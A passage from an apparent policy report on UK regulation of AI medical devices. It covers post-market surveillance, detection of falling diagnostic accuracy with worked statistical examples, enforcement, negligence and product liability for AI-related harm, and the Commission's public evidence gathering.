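DAC Beachcroft explains that the surveillance rules of June 2025 require a manufacturer to have a system that suits the device's type and risk and analyses data on quality, performance and safety. The manufacturer must look for possible improvements as well as faults. The rules also made most of the requirements for reporting serious incidents legally binding, where previously they had appeared only in MHRA guidance.

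A manufacturer normally has 15 days to report a serious incident. It has 10 days if someone has died or become unexpectedly and seriously ill, and two days if there is a serious threat to public health. It must update its safety report every year for Class IIb and III devices and every two years for Class IIa devices. Makers of Class I devices write a simpler report every three years.

The MHRA's blog post *Are you prepared for post market surveillance* (2025) described this as a "proactive approach to risk management", so a company cannot just wait for complaints. But the company writes its own surveillance plan, which should be proportionate to the device's risk, according to the MHRA's *Requirements of the manufacturer's PMS system*. A company with a modest plan may still rely largely on what customers tell it.

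The duty also ends with the lifetime of the last device of that model, according to the MHRA's guidance on *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*. If hospitals keep using the device after that, the MHRA only encourages the company to continue collecting data. AI software may need monitoring most in those years, because scanners and patients will have changed most by then.

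### Why incident reports miss AI failures

Errors in AI software can be harder to notice than a broken infusion pump, which sets off an alarm or which a nurse spots because the drug has stopped flowing. If software marks a chest X-ray as normal when it shows cancer, the result on the screen looks the same as a correct one. The patient goes home, and the doctor who finds the cancer a year later may work in another hospital and never see the first X-ray.

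A single error may not count as a fault. If a company states that its software finds 95% of cancers, the software can miss one cancer in 20 and still work as described. A problem would show up in the rate of misses, which no individual doctor can observe.

Near misses can give early warning of problems, but staff have little reason to report them. For example, a radiologist who notices that the software has missed a tumour may correct the scan report and move on to the next patient without reporting the software's error. In the call for evidence, one public body told the MHRA that companies should look for trends by analysing the causes of errors, "false negatives and near-misses". An industry organisation also wanted to move on from "reactive incident reporting".

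American experience supports the criticism. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) examined the US regulator's incident database for about 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for judging whether the devices were safe and effective.

### Published evidence of performance changing

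The most relevant British study, *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (De Vries et al., 2023), ran a commercial AI product on past mammograms from about 56,000 women in a breast screening programme. At its preset threshold, the product would have called back 48% of women for more tests, compared with 5% in the actual service. Adjusting the threshold reduced this to 13%. A software upgrade to the mammography machines then roughly tripled the share of women the product would have called back, and the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version.

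The study was retrospective, so the AI affected nobody's care. It shows that one company's routine upgrade can disrupt another company's product, and that the AI's maker might not hear about the upgrade. A change that large would at least be obvious within days, because the clinic would run out of appointments.

Missed cases are harder to see. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a tool that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of about 38,000 hospital stays at one health system, and the tool missed 67% of these cases at the threshold studied. It scored 0.63 for distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The developer had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83.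 The study showed that the tool performed worse than claimed, but not that its performance declined over time. Hospitals were already relying on the tool when outside researchers published these results.

Staff performance can change too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, comparing those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other things, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may also have changed, so the study does not prove that AI caused the fall. If it did, a company that monitored only its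 own software would not have detected the problem.

These studies show that performance can differ sharply from what a hospital expects, but they do not measure how often AI devices in the NHS deteriorate. Harvey, a radiologist who runs a consultancy on digital health regulation, wrote in *Sharp focus* (2026) that a decline "can go unnoticed for months". If that is right, nobody can yet know how common the problem is, which is a reason to monitor the devices.

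### The Commission's proposals for monitoring

According to the official announcement, AI devices would undergo "continuous, real-world monitoring" throughout their working life. Robinson quotes a milder recommendation, that the MHRA "continue to tailor" its surveillance requirements to a device's risks, benefits and uncertainty, so that oversight is effective and "resource-efficient". The two are compatible if monitoring never stops but varies in depth. Cancer-detection software might need monthly figures, for example, while a tool that measures the angle of a bent finger might need a yearly check.

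HTN's summary of the proposals lists more regular performance reporting first. A report every two years is too infrequent for software that changes four times a year. To be useful, the reports would have to give separate results, with case numbers, for each software version, hospital and patient group, because a national average could hide a failure in any one of them.

The MHRA had already consulted on sending such data to the regulator. In that consultation, 63% of respondents supported requiring manufacturers to upload surveillance data when they renewed a device's registration, and 35% opposed it. The published shares for all answers add up to 111%, so these figures are only a rough guide. Many of those who commented on surveillance reports also wanted them for Class I devices, which include much health software.

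The Commission also wanted processes for manufacturers to report falling performance and emerging risks. Under current law, a fall in accuracy that nobody has linked to an incident may not trigger a report. The new processes would need a threshold, or companies would disagree about what counts as a fall. A predetermined change control plan could supply one, because it already states the minimum results for each version. In March 2026 the commissioners agreed to consider how to build surveillance into these plans, according to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026).

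Better sharing of information depends on knowing which version of a product each hospital has, so the version control that the Commission recommended would also help here. If five hospitals have a new version that misses more cancers and five still have the old one, pooling their results would hide about half of the decline in performance.

HTN reports that the Commission wanted to improve the Yellow Card scheme. The most useful change might be a form designed for software, with questions about the version, what the software concluded, what the right answer was and how the reporter found out. Staff also need a reason to use the scheme, and they are unlikely to keep reporting errors if they never hear back. The Commission's *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes* show that commissioners had discussed giving staff better feedback about the incidents they report.

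Yellow Card reports cannot give a product's error rate, even with a good reporting form. Twenty reports about one product and two about another could mean that the first is worse, that ten times as many hospitals use it, or that its users are more conscientious about reporting. Anyone looking up a product in the Commission's proposed public search would have the same problem.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) singled out monitoring for praise. Stephen Harden, the college's president, said that getting monitoring right would give doctors the confidence to use AI while protecting patients. Radiologists use more AI than most doctors and are also the most likely to have to check it. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair,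 particularly welcomed the government's commitment to monitoring.

### One missed cancer, from the hospital to other users

Suppose a hospital upgrades the image processing on its X-ray machines in March, and its chest X-ray software starts to miss small tumours. In April the software marks a patient's X-ray as normal, and a busy radiologist agrees. In November the patient coughs up blood, and a scan finds lung cancer.

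Someone first has to review the April X-ray. If the hospital treats the cancer without checking old images, any software error goes unnoticed. If a radiologist does check and sees a faint shadow, she may reasonably conclude that her colleague missed it. To learn what the software did, she needs its original output, but the hospital may have kept only the final report.

The radiologist then has to report the problem outside the hospital. Under NHS guidance, organisations that use a device should help its developer understand how it is performing, and should report safety concerns directly to the MHRA through Yellow Card. The radiologist may not know about reporting to the MHRA, or may assume that telling the supplier is enough.

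To investigate, the manufacturer needs the X-ray, the software version and the machine's settings. The hospital may take weeks to approve releasing a patient's image. Even with all this information, the manufacturer could decide that one miss is within the expected error rate and close the case. It would probably reach a different conclusion if it knew that the hospital had upgraded its machines in March, but nobody may think to mention the upgrade.

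An analyst at the MHRA looks for similar reports, but may miss the connection if a second hospital has reported the same problem under the name of the software's reseller. If the analyst links the reports and the manufacturer confirms the fault, the manufacturer sends a safety notice to its other customers. Each hospital then has to check whether it uses the same image processing and, if so, stop or adjust the software and decide whether to recheck the X-rays taken since its own upgrade. If the notice sits unread in a shared inbox for a month, it does not protect that hospital's patients during that time.

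Even moderate losses along this route add up. If half of the remaining missed cases were lost at each of four steps (looking back, recognising the software's part, reporting it and investigating properly), only about six in every 100 would be properly investigated. The third phase of AI Airlock, which focuses on surveillance after sale, could test where real cases are lost.

The reporting chain is even weaker for products sold directly to the public, because it may not include a clinician or hospital. If an app wrongly reassures someone, that person might never connect a later diagnosis with it.

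### How long one hospital would take to notice

Systematic monitoring avoids some of these losses by counting errors instead of waiting for reports, but counting takes time when errors are rare.

Suppose 20 patients a month at one hospital have a cancer that is visible on a chest X-ray, and the software's sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%. The expected number of misses rises from one a month to two. But even without the fall, about 26% of months would have two or more misses, and after it, about 39% would still have one or none. A single month's figures are therefore very weak evidence of whether the software's sensitivity has fallen.

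A hospital could set an alarm to go off when misses reach a number that would be unlikely without a real decline. Each threshold in the table has a less than 5% chance of a false alarm.

| | One hospital, one month | One hospital, nine months | Ten hospitals, one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Expected misses at 95% sensitivity | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Expected misses at 90% sensitivity | 2 | 18 | 20 |
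| Misses that set off the alarm | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Chance of a false alarm | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of detecting the fall | 13% | 81% | 86% |

One hospital needs about nine months to have a good chance of detecting the fall, while ten hospitals that pool their results need about one month. Across the ten hospitals, the software would miss about 90 more cancers than before during nine months of separate monitoring, compared with about ten more than before during one month of pooled monitoring.

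However, pooling can miss a problem at a single hospital. If the fall affected only one of the ten, perhaps because only that one had upgraded its machines, total expected misses would rise from 10 to 11, and the pooled alarm would almost certainly not go off. Monitoring therefore has to cover each hospital as well as the total, and group hospitals by software version and equipment.

Checking every month also increases the number of false alarms. If ten hospitals together had a 4% chance of a false alarm each month, they would have roughly a 40% chance of at least one in a year. Somebody has to investigate each one, or staff will learn to ignore them. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but take longer to detect a real fall.

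The figures in the table are calculated as if the hospitals learned about every missed cancer straight away. In practice, many misses are discovered only when the patient becomes ill. If that took a year on average, pooling would cut the counting from nine months to one, but the total delay would fall only from about 21 months to 13.

### Who would collect the data, check the diagnosis and pay

Some warning signs can be spotted without knowing the correct diagnosis. If the software normally flags 20% of X-rays and suddenly flags only 10%, something has changed, and a computer can detect the drop within days. This kind of monitoring is cheap and would have caught the problem with the mammography machines.

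Counting flags would not catch the fall in the example above. If a hospital took 3,000 chest X-rays a month, the device would normally flag about 600, and one extra missed cancer would reduce that to 599. The hospital could detect the miss only by checking the device's results against the correct diagnoses.

Asking radiologists to recheck a random sample would not help much either. The software in the example clears about 2,400 X-rays a month, including two that show cancers it missed. A radiologist who reread 100 of these every month would find about one missed cancer a year.

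Hospitals would do better to link the software's past answers to later cancer diagnoses. England has a national cancer registry, so a central body could probably make the links for many hospitals at once. That would save radiologists' time and include patients who went to a different hospital. But it would require a legal basis for using the records, and confidentiality was among respondents' main concerns in the call for evidence. The central body could reduce the risk to confidentiality by doing the analysis itself and giving companies only the results.

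Registries would not solve the problem for every product. No national database records whether an AI scribe left out an allergy or whether a chatbot's advice delayed a visit to the doctor. For these products, clinicians would have to compare samples of the output with the original conversations, which costs more and is possible only if the hospital kept them.

Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation said in the MHRA's announcement that "the real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to use and monitor AI safely. Harvey thought that monitoring could benefit patients and developers, but only with proper enforcement and funding. Neither would have to fund the monitoring themselves, but their point is hard to dispute, because hospitals given a duty to monitor without money for it would have to take staff from other work.

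Companies such as Newton's Tree could do part of the monitoring for a fee. Shuaib, its chief executive, called the Commission's emphasis on continuous monitoring "exactly right". An outside firm has an advantage because it can compare the same product across several hospitals and has no product of its own to defend. It would be less independent if the manufacturer chose it and could replace it after a bad report.

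Manufacturers have their own reasons to want the data. Clare Fripp of Philips said that real-world evidence can improve products and demonstrate their value as well as detect risk. It therefore seems fair for manufacturers to pay most of the cost while someone else chooses the analyst. Manufacturers would probably pass the cost on in their prices. A charge based on sales would be better than a flat charge, which would be hardest on small companies.

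### Fines and other enforcement powers

The MHRA can already act against a company that ignores its duties. The NHS's *Post-market surveillance of medical devices* (2023) warned developers that prosecution by the MHRA could lead to six months in prison or an unlimited fine. The agency can also issue formal notices that require information or restrict the supply of a device.

According to HTN, the Commission wanted stronger enforcement, such as financial penalties for manufacturers that break the law. Courts can already impose fines, so the useful change would be to let the MHRA impose penalties itself. Prosecution is slow, expensive and disproportionate when a surveillance report is three months late, so a regulator that must choose mainly between prosecuting and sending a warning letter will usually send the letter.

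ABHI, the trade body that had complained that enforcement was barely visible among self-declared products, welcomed the Commission's "proportionate, predictable and lifecycle-based approach". Its September statement did not mention fines. Its members would presumably support penalties for competitors that skip their duties, but might worry about penalties for honest mistakes.

Their worry would be justified if the MHRA fined companies because their products had become less accurate. A company that expected a fine for reporting a fall in sensitivity would have a good reason not to measure it. The MHRA should instead penalise companies for failing to monitor, hiding results or reporting them late, so that a company is always better off looking for problems and reporting them promptly.

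The size of a fine matters less than the chance of being caught. Suppose a company can earn another £500,000 by delaying a report until after a large sale. If the MHRA would discover one such delay in ten, the fine would have to exceed £5 million to make delaying unprofitable on average. If it would discover half of them, a fine just over £1 million would be enough. Performance data from hospitals would raise the chance of discovery, so monitoring and enforcement depend on each other.

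### Which changes need legislation

The Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 allows ministers to amend the device regulations after consultation and with Parliament's approval, so most of the proposals should not need a new Act. The Act also provides for civil penalties as an alternative to prosecution, and ministers would probably need only supplementary regulations and published guidance to bring them into use.

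| Change | What it would probably need |
|---|---|
| A better Yellow Card form, publicity and feedback to people who report | No new law |
| Guidance on what a good performance report contains | No new law, but companies would not have to follow it |
| A duty to report more often, or to report falling accuracy | Amended device regulations |
| A duty to make each device's version identifiable in use | Amended device regulations |
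| Civil penalties that the MHRA imposes itself | Regulations under the 2021 Act |
| Powers over health software that is not a medical device | A new Act |

Requiring hospitals to monitor AI is harder, because device law places surveillance duties on manufacturers. The 2021 Act allows ministers to set up information systems on the safety and performance of devices, and regulations under it could require healthcare providers to supply data. A general duty on hospitals to monitor AI would go further. The NHS could impose one through its contracts and standards without legislation, but the MHRA could not then enforce it.

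A company that also sold its product in Northern Ireland, where EU surveillance rules apply, might have to report the same fall in accuracy in two different ways.

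## Who is responsible when AI contributes to harm

When a patient is harmed after a hospital relied on AI, the hospital usually has to answer the compensation claim, and the clinician who accepted the AI's result may also face a professional investigation. The Commission wanted companies, hospitals and regulators to take on more of the work of keeping AI safe, so that less fell to individual clinicians. It proposed much less on who should pay compensation when that work fails.

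### The shared-responsibility model

The Commission called its proposal a "shared-responsibility model", according to HTN. Combined with its other recommendations, the model would divide the work roughly as follows:

- Manufacturers would build a safe product, explain its limits, monitor it and report any fall in performance.
- Hospitals and GP practices would check that they were ready to use the product, put risk controls in place and train their staff.
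- Clinicians would use the product for its intended purpose, apply their own judgement and report problems.
- Regulators would set the rules, authorise planned changes, share safety information and act against companies that broke the law.

Most of these duties already exist in some form. The Commission's main addition was to ask that the parties agree on them in advance and that hospitals get help meeting them. When parties share a responsibility, each may assume another is dealing with it. A hospital might assume the manufacturer is checking its software's accuracy on the hospital's own patients, while the manufacturer assumes the hospital will report any problem.

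### What the contracts would record

To prevent such gaps and relieve frontline staff, the Commission recommended that a contract between a manufacturer and a healthcare provider set out the risk controls and regulatory commitments of both. For chest X-ray software, the contract might include commitments like these, which are illustrative:

| Risk | The manufacturer would | The hospital would |
|---|---|---|
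| New X-ray equipment changes the images | List the machines and settings it has tested | Give notice of an upgrade and retest the software before relying on it |
| An update makes the software worse | Announce the update and supply results for each patient group | Record the date on which it installed each version |
| Radiologists rely on the software too much | Publish the kinds of cancer it tends to miss | Allow enough time for each X-ray and test staff with known errors |
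| The software misses a cancer | Investigate within an agreed time | Keep the software's original output and release the X-ray promptly |

A contract between a hospital and a manufacturer binds only those two parties. The hospital could use it to recover money from the manufacturer, but not as a defence against a patient who sued.

A hospital may also have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published four days after the Commission's report, that large technology companies had "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Smaller developers can also be left with liability. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* points out that a company that builds a medical product on another firm's general-purpose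 model may accept liability to a hospital and be unable to pass it back to the model's supplier.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published AI guidance on the day the Commission reported. It advises hospitals to require that manufacturers hold enough indemnity cover, and to agree a clear way of recovering money after a claim. The amount of cover matters because one software fault can harm many patients. Suppose a contract caps the manufacturer's liability at £1 million, and a faulty update delays diagnosis for ten patients whose claims cost £300,000 each. The manufacturer would pay £1 million, and the NHS would have to pay the other £2 million.

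Hospitals often buy software through national NHS and government purchasing frameworks. Writing the commitments into those frameworks would probably protect a small hospital better than asking it to negotiate alone with a multinational company.

### AI readiness

The Commission wanted hospitals to treat AI readiness as part of good governance and clinical safety. It recommended that the Department of Health and Social Care and its counterparts in the devolved nations develop an AI readiness toolbox, with material tailored to specific medical products. Hospitals would use it to assess whether they were ready for a product, choose risk controls and decide who would oversee its use. They would also share their methods and, in return, could consult a repository of what other hospitals had done.

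NHS Resolution's guidance gives a good idea of what a hospital might check before it switched on the X-ray software:

1. Is the software a medical device, and does the hospital plan to use it only for its intended purpose?
2. Does it meet the NHS's clinical safety standards, and has the hospital assessed the risks to patients' data?
3. Do staff know how the software works, when it tends to fail and what they should tell patients?
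4. Can the hospital show which version it was using on any given day?
5. Who watches for a fall in accuracy, how large a fall triggers action, and who can change that threshold?

A hospital should also test the software on its own past X-rays. A hospital that sees 20 patients a month with lung cancer visible on an X-ray would have about 240 of these X-rays from the past year. If the manufacturer claimed a sensitivity of 95%, the hospital would expect the software to miss about 12 of them. If it missed 30, the hospital would have good reason not to use it.

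Self-assessment has the same weakness for hospitals as for manufacturers that declare their own products Class I. A hospital that has already bought the software, or is short of radiologists, will be inclined to judge itself ready. In March, the commissioners had discussed accrediting hospitals, which would have brought in an outside judge at a higher cost. The Care Quality Commission could provide some of the same scrutiny by asking to see the self-assessment when it inspects.

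The repository will be most useful if hospitals report what went wrong. They may hesitate if they fear a lawsuit or a complaint from the supplier, and a repository of only successes would make products look safer than they are. The contracts could help by stating that a hospital may share its test results.

### How negligence law applies to AI

A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused them harm as a result. Courts judge a doctor's care by the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did. Under the later *Bolitho* case, a judge can reject that opinion if it does not stand up to logical analysis.

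British courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI. To reduce the uncertainty, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement in July 2026. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explains how existing law deals with harm that nobody intended. The statement does not bind judges, but they have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*.

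The Taskforce expects *Bolam* to remain central, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). A clinician who does not understand a tool well enough, or does not properly oversee its output, risks a finding of negligence. A clinician who refuses to use a good tool might also be found negligent. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who, for no logical reason, ignores an AI system that is effective at finding tumours.

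Patients normally sue the hospital rather than the doctor, because an employer is legally responsible for its employees' negligence at work. This rule, called *vicarious liability*, does not make a hospital responsible for the AI's own mistakes, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be negligent. But a hospital also has a *non-delegable duty* to its patients, so when it gives a task to someone else, it is still responsible for how carefully they do it. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, gives the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide.

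NHS Resolution's schemes cover care that involves AI, even if an employee uses a tool that the hospital has not approved. They do not pay for a clinician's defence against criminal charges of gross negligence. NHS England guidance warned that GP practices may also be liable for claims involving AI scribes, according to Pulse's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS*.

### One missed cancer and the people who could have prevented it

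In April, after a hospital upgraded its X-ray machines' image processing, AI software and a radiologist both missed a lung cancer that doctors found in November. Everyone involved had only part of the information needed to prevent the mistake.

| | What they knew in April | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | How its product performed in tests, and perhaps that image processing could affect it | Told hospitals to retest after any upgrade, or designed the software to reject unfamiliar images |
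| Supplier of the X-ray machines | That the upgrade changed the images | Warned hospitals that use AI |
| Hospital | That it had upgraded the machines and was using the software | Retested the software on the new images |
| Radiologist | What the X-ray looked like and what the software had concluded | Read the X-ray as if the software had not |
| MHRA | Any similar reports from other hospitals | Warned this hospital |
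| Patient | Perhaps not even that the hospital used AI | Very little |

The hospital was probably in the best position to prevent the error, because it knew about both the upgrade and the software. The radiologist was the last person who could have caught it, but she may have known nothing about its cause.

If the patient sued, medical experts would look at the April X-ray. If they agreed that any competent radiologist should have reported the shadow, the radiologist would have been negligent, however reassuring the software's answer was, and the hospital would be liable. An analysis published by i-law, a legal information service, supports this view, predicting that the ordinary *Bolam* test will apply when a professional double-checks an AI's reading of an image.

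If the shadow was so faint that many careful radiologists would have missed it, the patient's case would be harder. He could argue that the hospital should have retested the software after the upgrade, and this argument would be fairly strong if the manufacturer had told hospitals to retest. He could also rely on the hospital's non-delegable duty, but lawyers are less sure how far it extends. Clyde & Co think a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its tool was defective, but they also expect defendants to argue that a claim fails if the clinician reasonably relied on the tool's wrong answer. A likely way to reconcile these views is that the hospital is liable for the developer's carelessness, but not for an error that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

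The patient would then have to prove that the delay harmed him. In medical negligence claims, English courts generally do not compensate a patient for losing a chance of recovery that was already below 50%. If his chance of a cure was 60% in April and 20% in November, he could show that he would probably have been cured without the delay. If it was 40% in April, he could not, even if it had fallen to zero by November. He might still receive compensation for extra pain or a shorter life.

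He may also need to show what the software's output would have been without the fault. An expert could run the April X-ray through the same version of the software with the old and new image processing, but only if someone had kept that version and the original image. If a party failed to keep records it should have kept, a court may treat the patient's evidence more generously, which Mandagere calls "claimant benevolence". Hospitals and developers therefore have a good reason to keep the software's output as well as the radiologist's report.

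### Why patients seldom sue the software company

The patient could sue the software company for negligence instead. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce thought a developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that its product was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. In the X-ray case, much would depend on whether the company knew that image processing could affect the software's results. Evidence of this would be in the company's files. The claim might fail if a reasonable programmer could not have predicted the fault.

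A developer is more likely to be liable if its system works without human input, according to the Taskforce's statement as reported by Pinsent Masons. A company whose software issued normal X-ray reports by itself would therefore face greater legal risk than one whose software only advised a radiologist. For now, NHS Resolution thinks it "far more likely" that patients will sue the NHS organisation that treated them than the developer.

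*Product liability* does not depend on fault. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer that took all reasonable care must still compensate people injured by its defective product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. But the Act was written for physical goods. Clyde & Co explain that, as the Act is currently understood, a chatbot that a clinician consults may not count as a product, while X-ray equipment with built-in AI might.

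A patient harmed by a software error might be able to claim against the producer without proving fault if the hospital bought a machine with the software installed, but probably not if it downloaded the same software separately. This difference is hard to defend because the error and the injury would be identical.

Even a patient who can claim under the Act would have to prove that the software was defective. One missed cancer would not be enough, because software that works as described still misses some. The patient would need evidence about its results on many X-rays, which the company or the hospital holds. A claim also normally expires ten years after the producer supplied the product. NHS Resolution warns that the law may not cover delayed harm, and harm from a diagnostic tool's mistake can take years to appear.

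An NHS hospital that has compensated a patient can ask a court to make the developer contribute, but only if the developer is also legally liable for the harm. If the software does not legally count as a product and the patient could not prove that the developer was negligent, the hospital can recover only what its contract allows.

### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

A *liability sink* is a person who absorbs the legal blame for a system's failures. Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024) applied the idea to clinicians. Usually, an AI system turns electronic data into a recommendation, and the clinician, who also knows the patient's circumstances, makes the final decision. The clinician is then responsible for the decision but had no control over how the AI reached its recommendation. Fotheringham and Smith, in *Accidental injustice*, also thought that courts in England and Wales would probably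 hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by software defects.

According to Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), a doctor may face a claim for rejecting correct advice from an AI or for following incorrect advice. Medical Protection, which defends doctors and covers some of them against claims, thinks this is unfair because doctors have little control over how the software works.

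NHS doctors rarely pay for software errors personally, though the phrase "liability sink" can suggest that they do. The hospital is liable for their negligence, and NHS Resolution's scheme pays the damages with health service money, which comes from taxpayers. A doctor may still face years of investigation, and may have to defend their right to practise before the General Medical Council. Private doctors are more exposed because they have to arrange their own cover.

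*AI in the NHS*, the law firm JMW's commentary on negligence claims, calls Medical Protection's fears "misplaced". It argues that clinicians must verify an AI's advice with their own judgement, and that the law has adapted to new medical techniques before.

JMW's argument is strong where a clinician can check the advice. In one of Medical Protection's hypothetical cases, an AI tool recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a 69-year-old woman who has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. Her GP agrees, and a week later she is in hospital with serious bleeding. The GP could have compared the recommendation with her blood tests and asked whether her illness had affected them. It seems reasonable to expect that of a GP, even if the developer should share the liability, as Medical Protection argues.

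The argument is weaker for the X-ray, because checking the software's answer means repeating the whole task, and there is evidence that people do this badly once they have seen the answer. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists graded mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced readers chose the right grade about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from about 80% to 20%. These results suggest that even experts are an unreliable safeguard against an AI's mistakes. They do not show how many AI errors get past radiologists in the NHS, because this was an exercise and a wrong grade is not always a missed cancer.

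Practice is unlikely to solve the problem, because each radiologist sees too few of the software's errors. If ten radiologists shared the 2,400 X-rays that the software clears each month, two of which show cancers it missed, each would check about 2,900 a year and see only two or three errors.

Better records would help establish what a clinician did. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to document how clinicians considered an AI's output and why they followed or overrode it. But a radiologist who reads 60 X-rays a day and spends one minute documenting each would spend an hour a day writing notes. A system that automatically recorded whether she had read the image before opening the AI's answer would probably provide better evidence with much less work.

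### The recommendation that Medical Protection missed

The Commission recognised that clinicians could become liability sinks, and said professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. Sarah Townley, deputy medical director at Medical Protection, particularly welcomed this, but found it "disappointing" that the report made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law.

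Medical Protection had called in June for legislation to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, so that an injured patient could claim from a developer, manufacturer or supplier without proving carelessness. This would also reduce the cost of claims against the doctors Medical Protection covers, so it has a financial interest in the reform. Still, it makes a good argument that liability gives developers a reason to design safer products, since they control the design and can correct an error for every hospital at once.

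The Commission may have had a practical reason for leaving the subject alone. The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, was already reviewing it. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describes the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. On 8 October 2026, two days after the government accepted the health recommendations, the Law Commission published its provisional proposals. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page lists several that would help the patient in the X-ray case:

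- Software and AI systems would count as products, whether a customer downloaded them or bought them inside a machine.
- If proving a defect was exceptionally difficult, a court could presume that there was one unless the producer showed otherwise.
- The time limit would rise to 25 years for harm that was slow to appear, and would restart after the producer substantially modified the product.

With these changes, the patient could claim against the software company regardless of how the hospital had obtained the software. He would still have to show that the delay harmed him, and the company would keep its existing defences. The hospital could also recover money from the company more easily, because both would more often be liable for the same harm.

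The proposals cover most of what Medical Protection asked for, so the gap in the health report now matters less than it seemed to in September. But the proposals are a long way from becoming law. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027. The government would then have to decide whether to accept them, and Parliament would have to pass legislation.

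The law in Northern Ireland may change much sooner. A new EU directive treats software as a product and allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. Medical Protection expected it to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026 under the post-Brexit arrangements. A patient in Belfast could then have a claim against a software company that a patient in Birmingham with the same injury would not have.

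### The proposal on redress

Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said that patients wanted "clear accountability if things go wrong" and that the recommendations delivered it, according to Healthcare Management. The recommendations clarify who should do what to keep AI safe, but they offer less help to patients who have already been harmed.

The Commission recommended that the Department of Health and Social Care bring together healthcare organisations from England and the devolved nations. HTN reports that these organisations would work to ensure that patients have access to redress if their care "falls below what is reasonably expected". The proposal creates no right to compensation and no fund to pay it.

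The wording is also close to the existing test for negligence. If the radiologist, the hospital and the developer had all taken reasonable care and the software still missed the cancer, the patient's care might not have fallen below what was reasonably expected, and he could receive no compensation. A no-fault scheme would cover him. New Zealand has one for injuries caused by medical treatment, and patients there do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Such a scheme would cost public money, and it could weaken developers' reasons to make their products safer unless they helped to pay for it.

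The organisations could take a more modest step without new law by agreeing that a hospital will tell a patient when AI may have contributed to harm, keep the evidence and give the patient one place to complain. The hospital would then deal with the software company itself, so the patient would not have to work out whose mistake it was before asking for help.

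## What the public wants and what patients would be told

The Commission's research found that many people in the UK would accept AI in their healthcare if it was accurate and a clinician kept control of it. They also wanted to know when the NHS was using it. In response, the Commission proposed keeping patients informed about AI and letting the public look up a device's safety record.

### Who the 12,000 people were

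The MHRA said in September that the Commission had gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, and called this the UK's largest exercise of its kind on regulating healthcare technology. The announcement did not break the number down. Most of the figures below come from the UK government's June 2026 summary of the research.

| Method | Date | People |
|---|---|---|
| Health Foundation survey of the public | July to October 2025 | 8,000 |
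| Health Foundation survey of NHS staff | July to October 2025 | 2,027 |
| Ipsos poll of UK adults | December 2025 | 2,214 |
| Call for evidence | December 2025 to February 2026 | 761 responses |
| Discussions with healthcare professionals | February and March 2026 | 117 |
| National Voices workshops | March 2026 | 26 |
| Health Foundation and Ipsos workshops | March and April 2026 | 78 |
| Public webinar | May 2026 | 363 who joined live |

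These add up to about 13,600 people, although some may have taken part more than once. About nine in ten answered a survey or poll. The MHRA could not have reached 12,000 without the Health Foundation's annual survey, because the rest add up to fewer than 3,600 people.

That survey ran from 30 July to 1 October 2025, according to Digital Health's *Support for NHS tech and AI is not evenly distributed, finds study*. The Commission launched on 26 September, so most people probably answered before it existed. The survey is still useful evidence of public attitudes, but most of the 12,000 respondents answered set questions about NHS technology and did not comment on any idea the Commission was considering.

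### What the 78 workshop participants concluded

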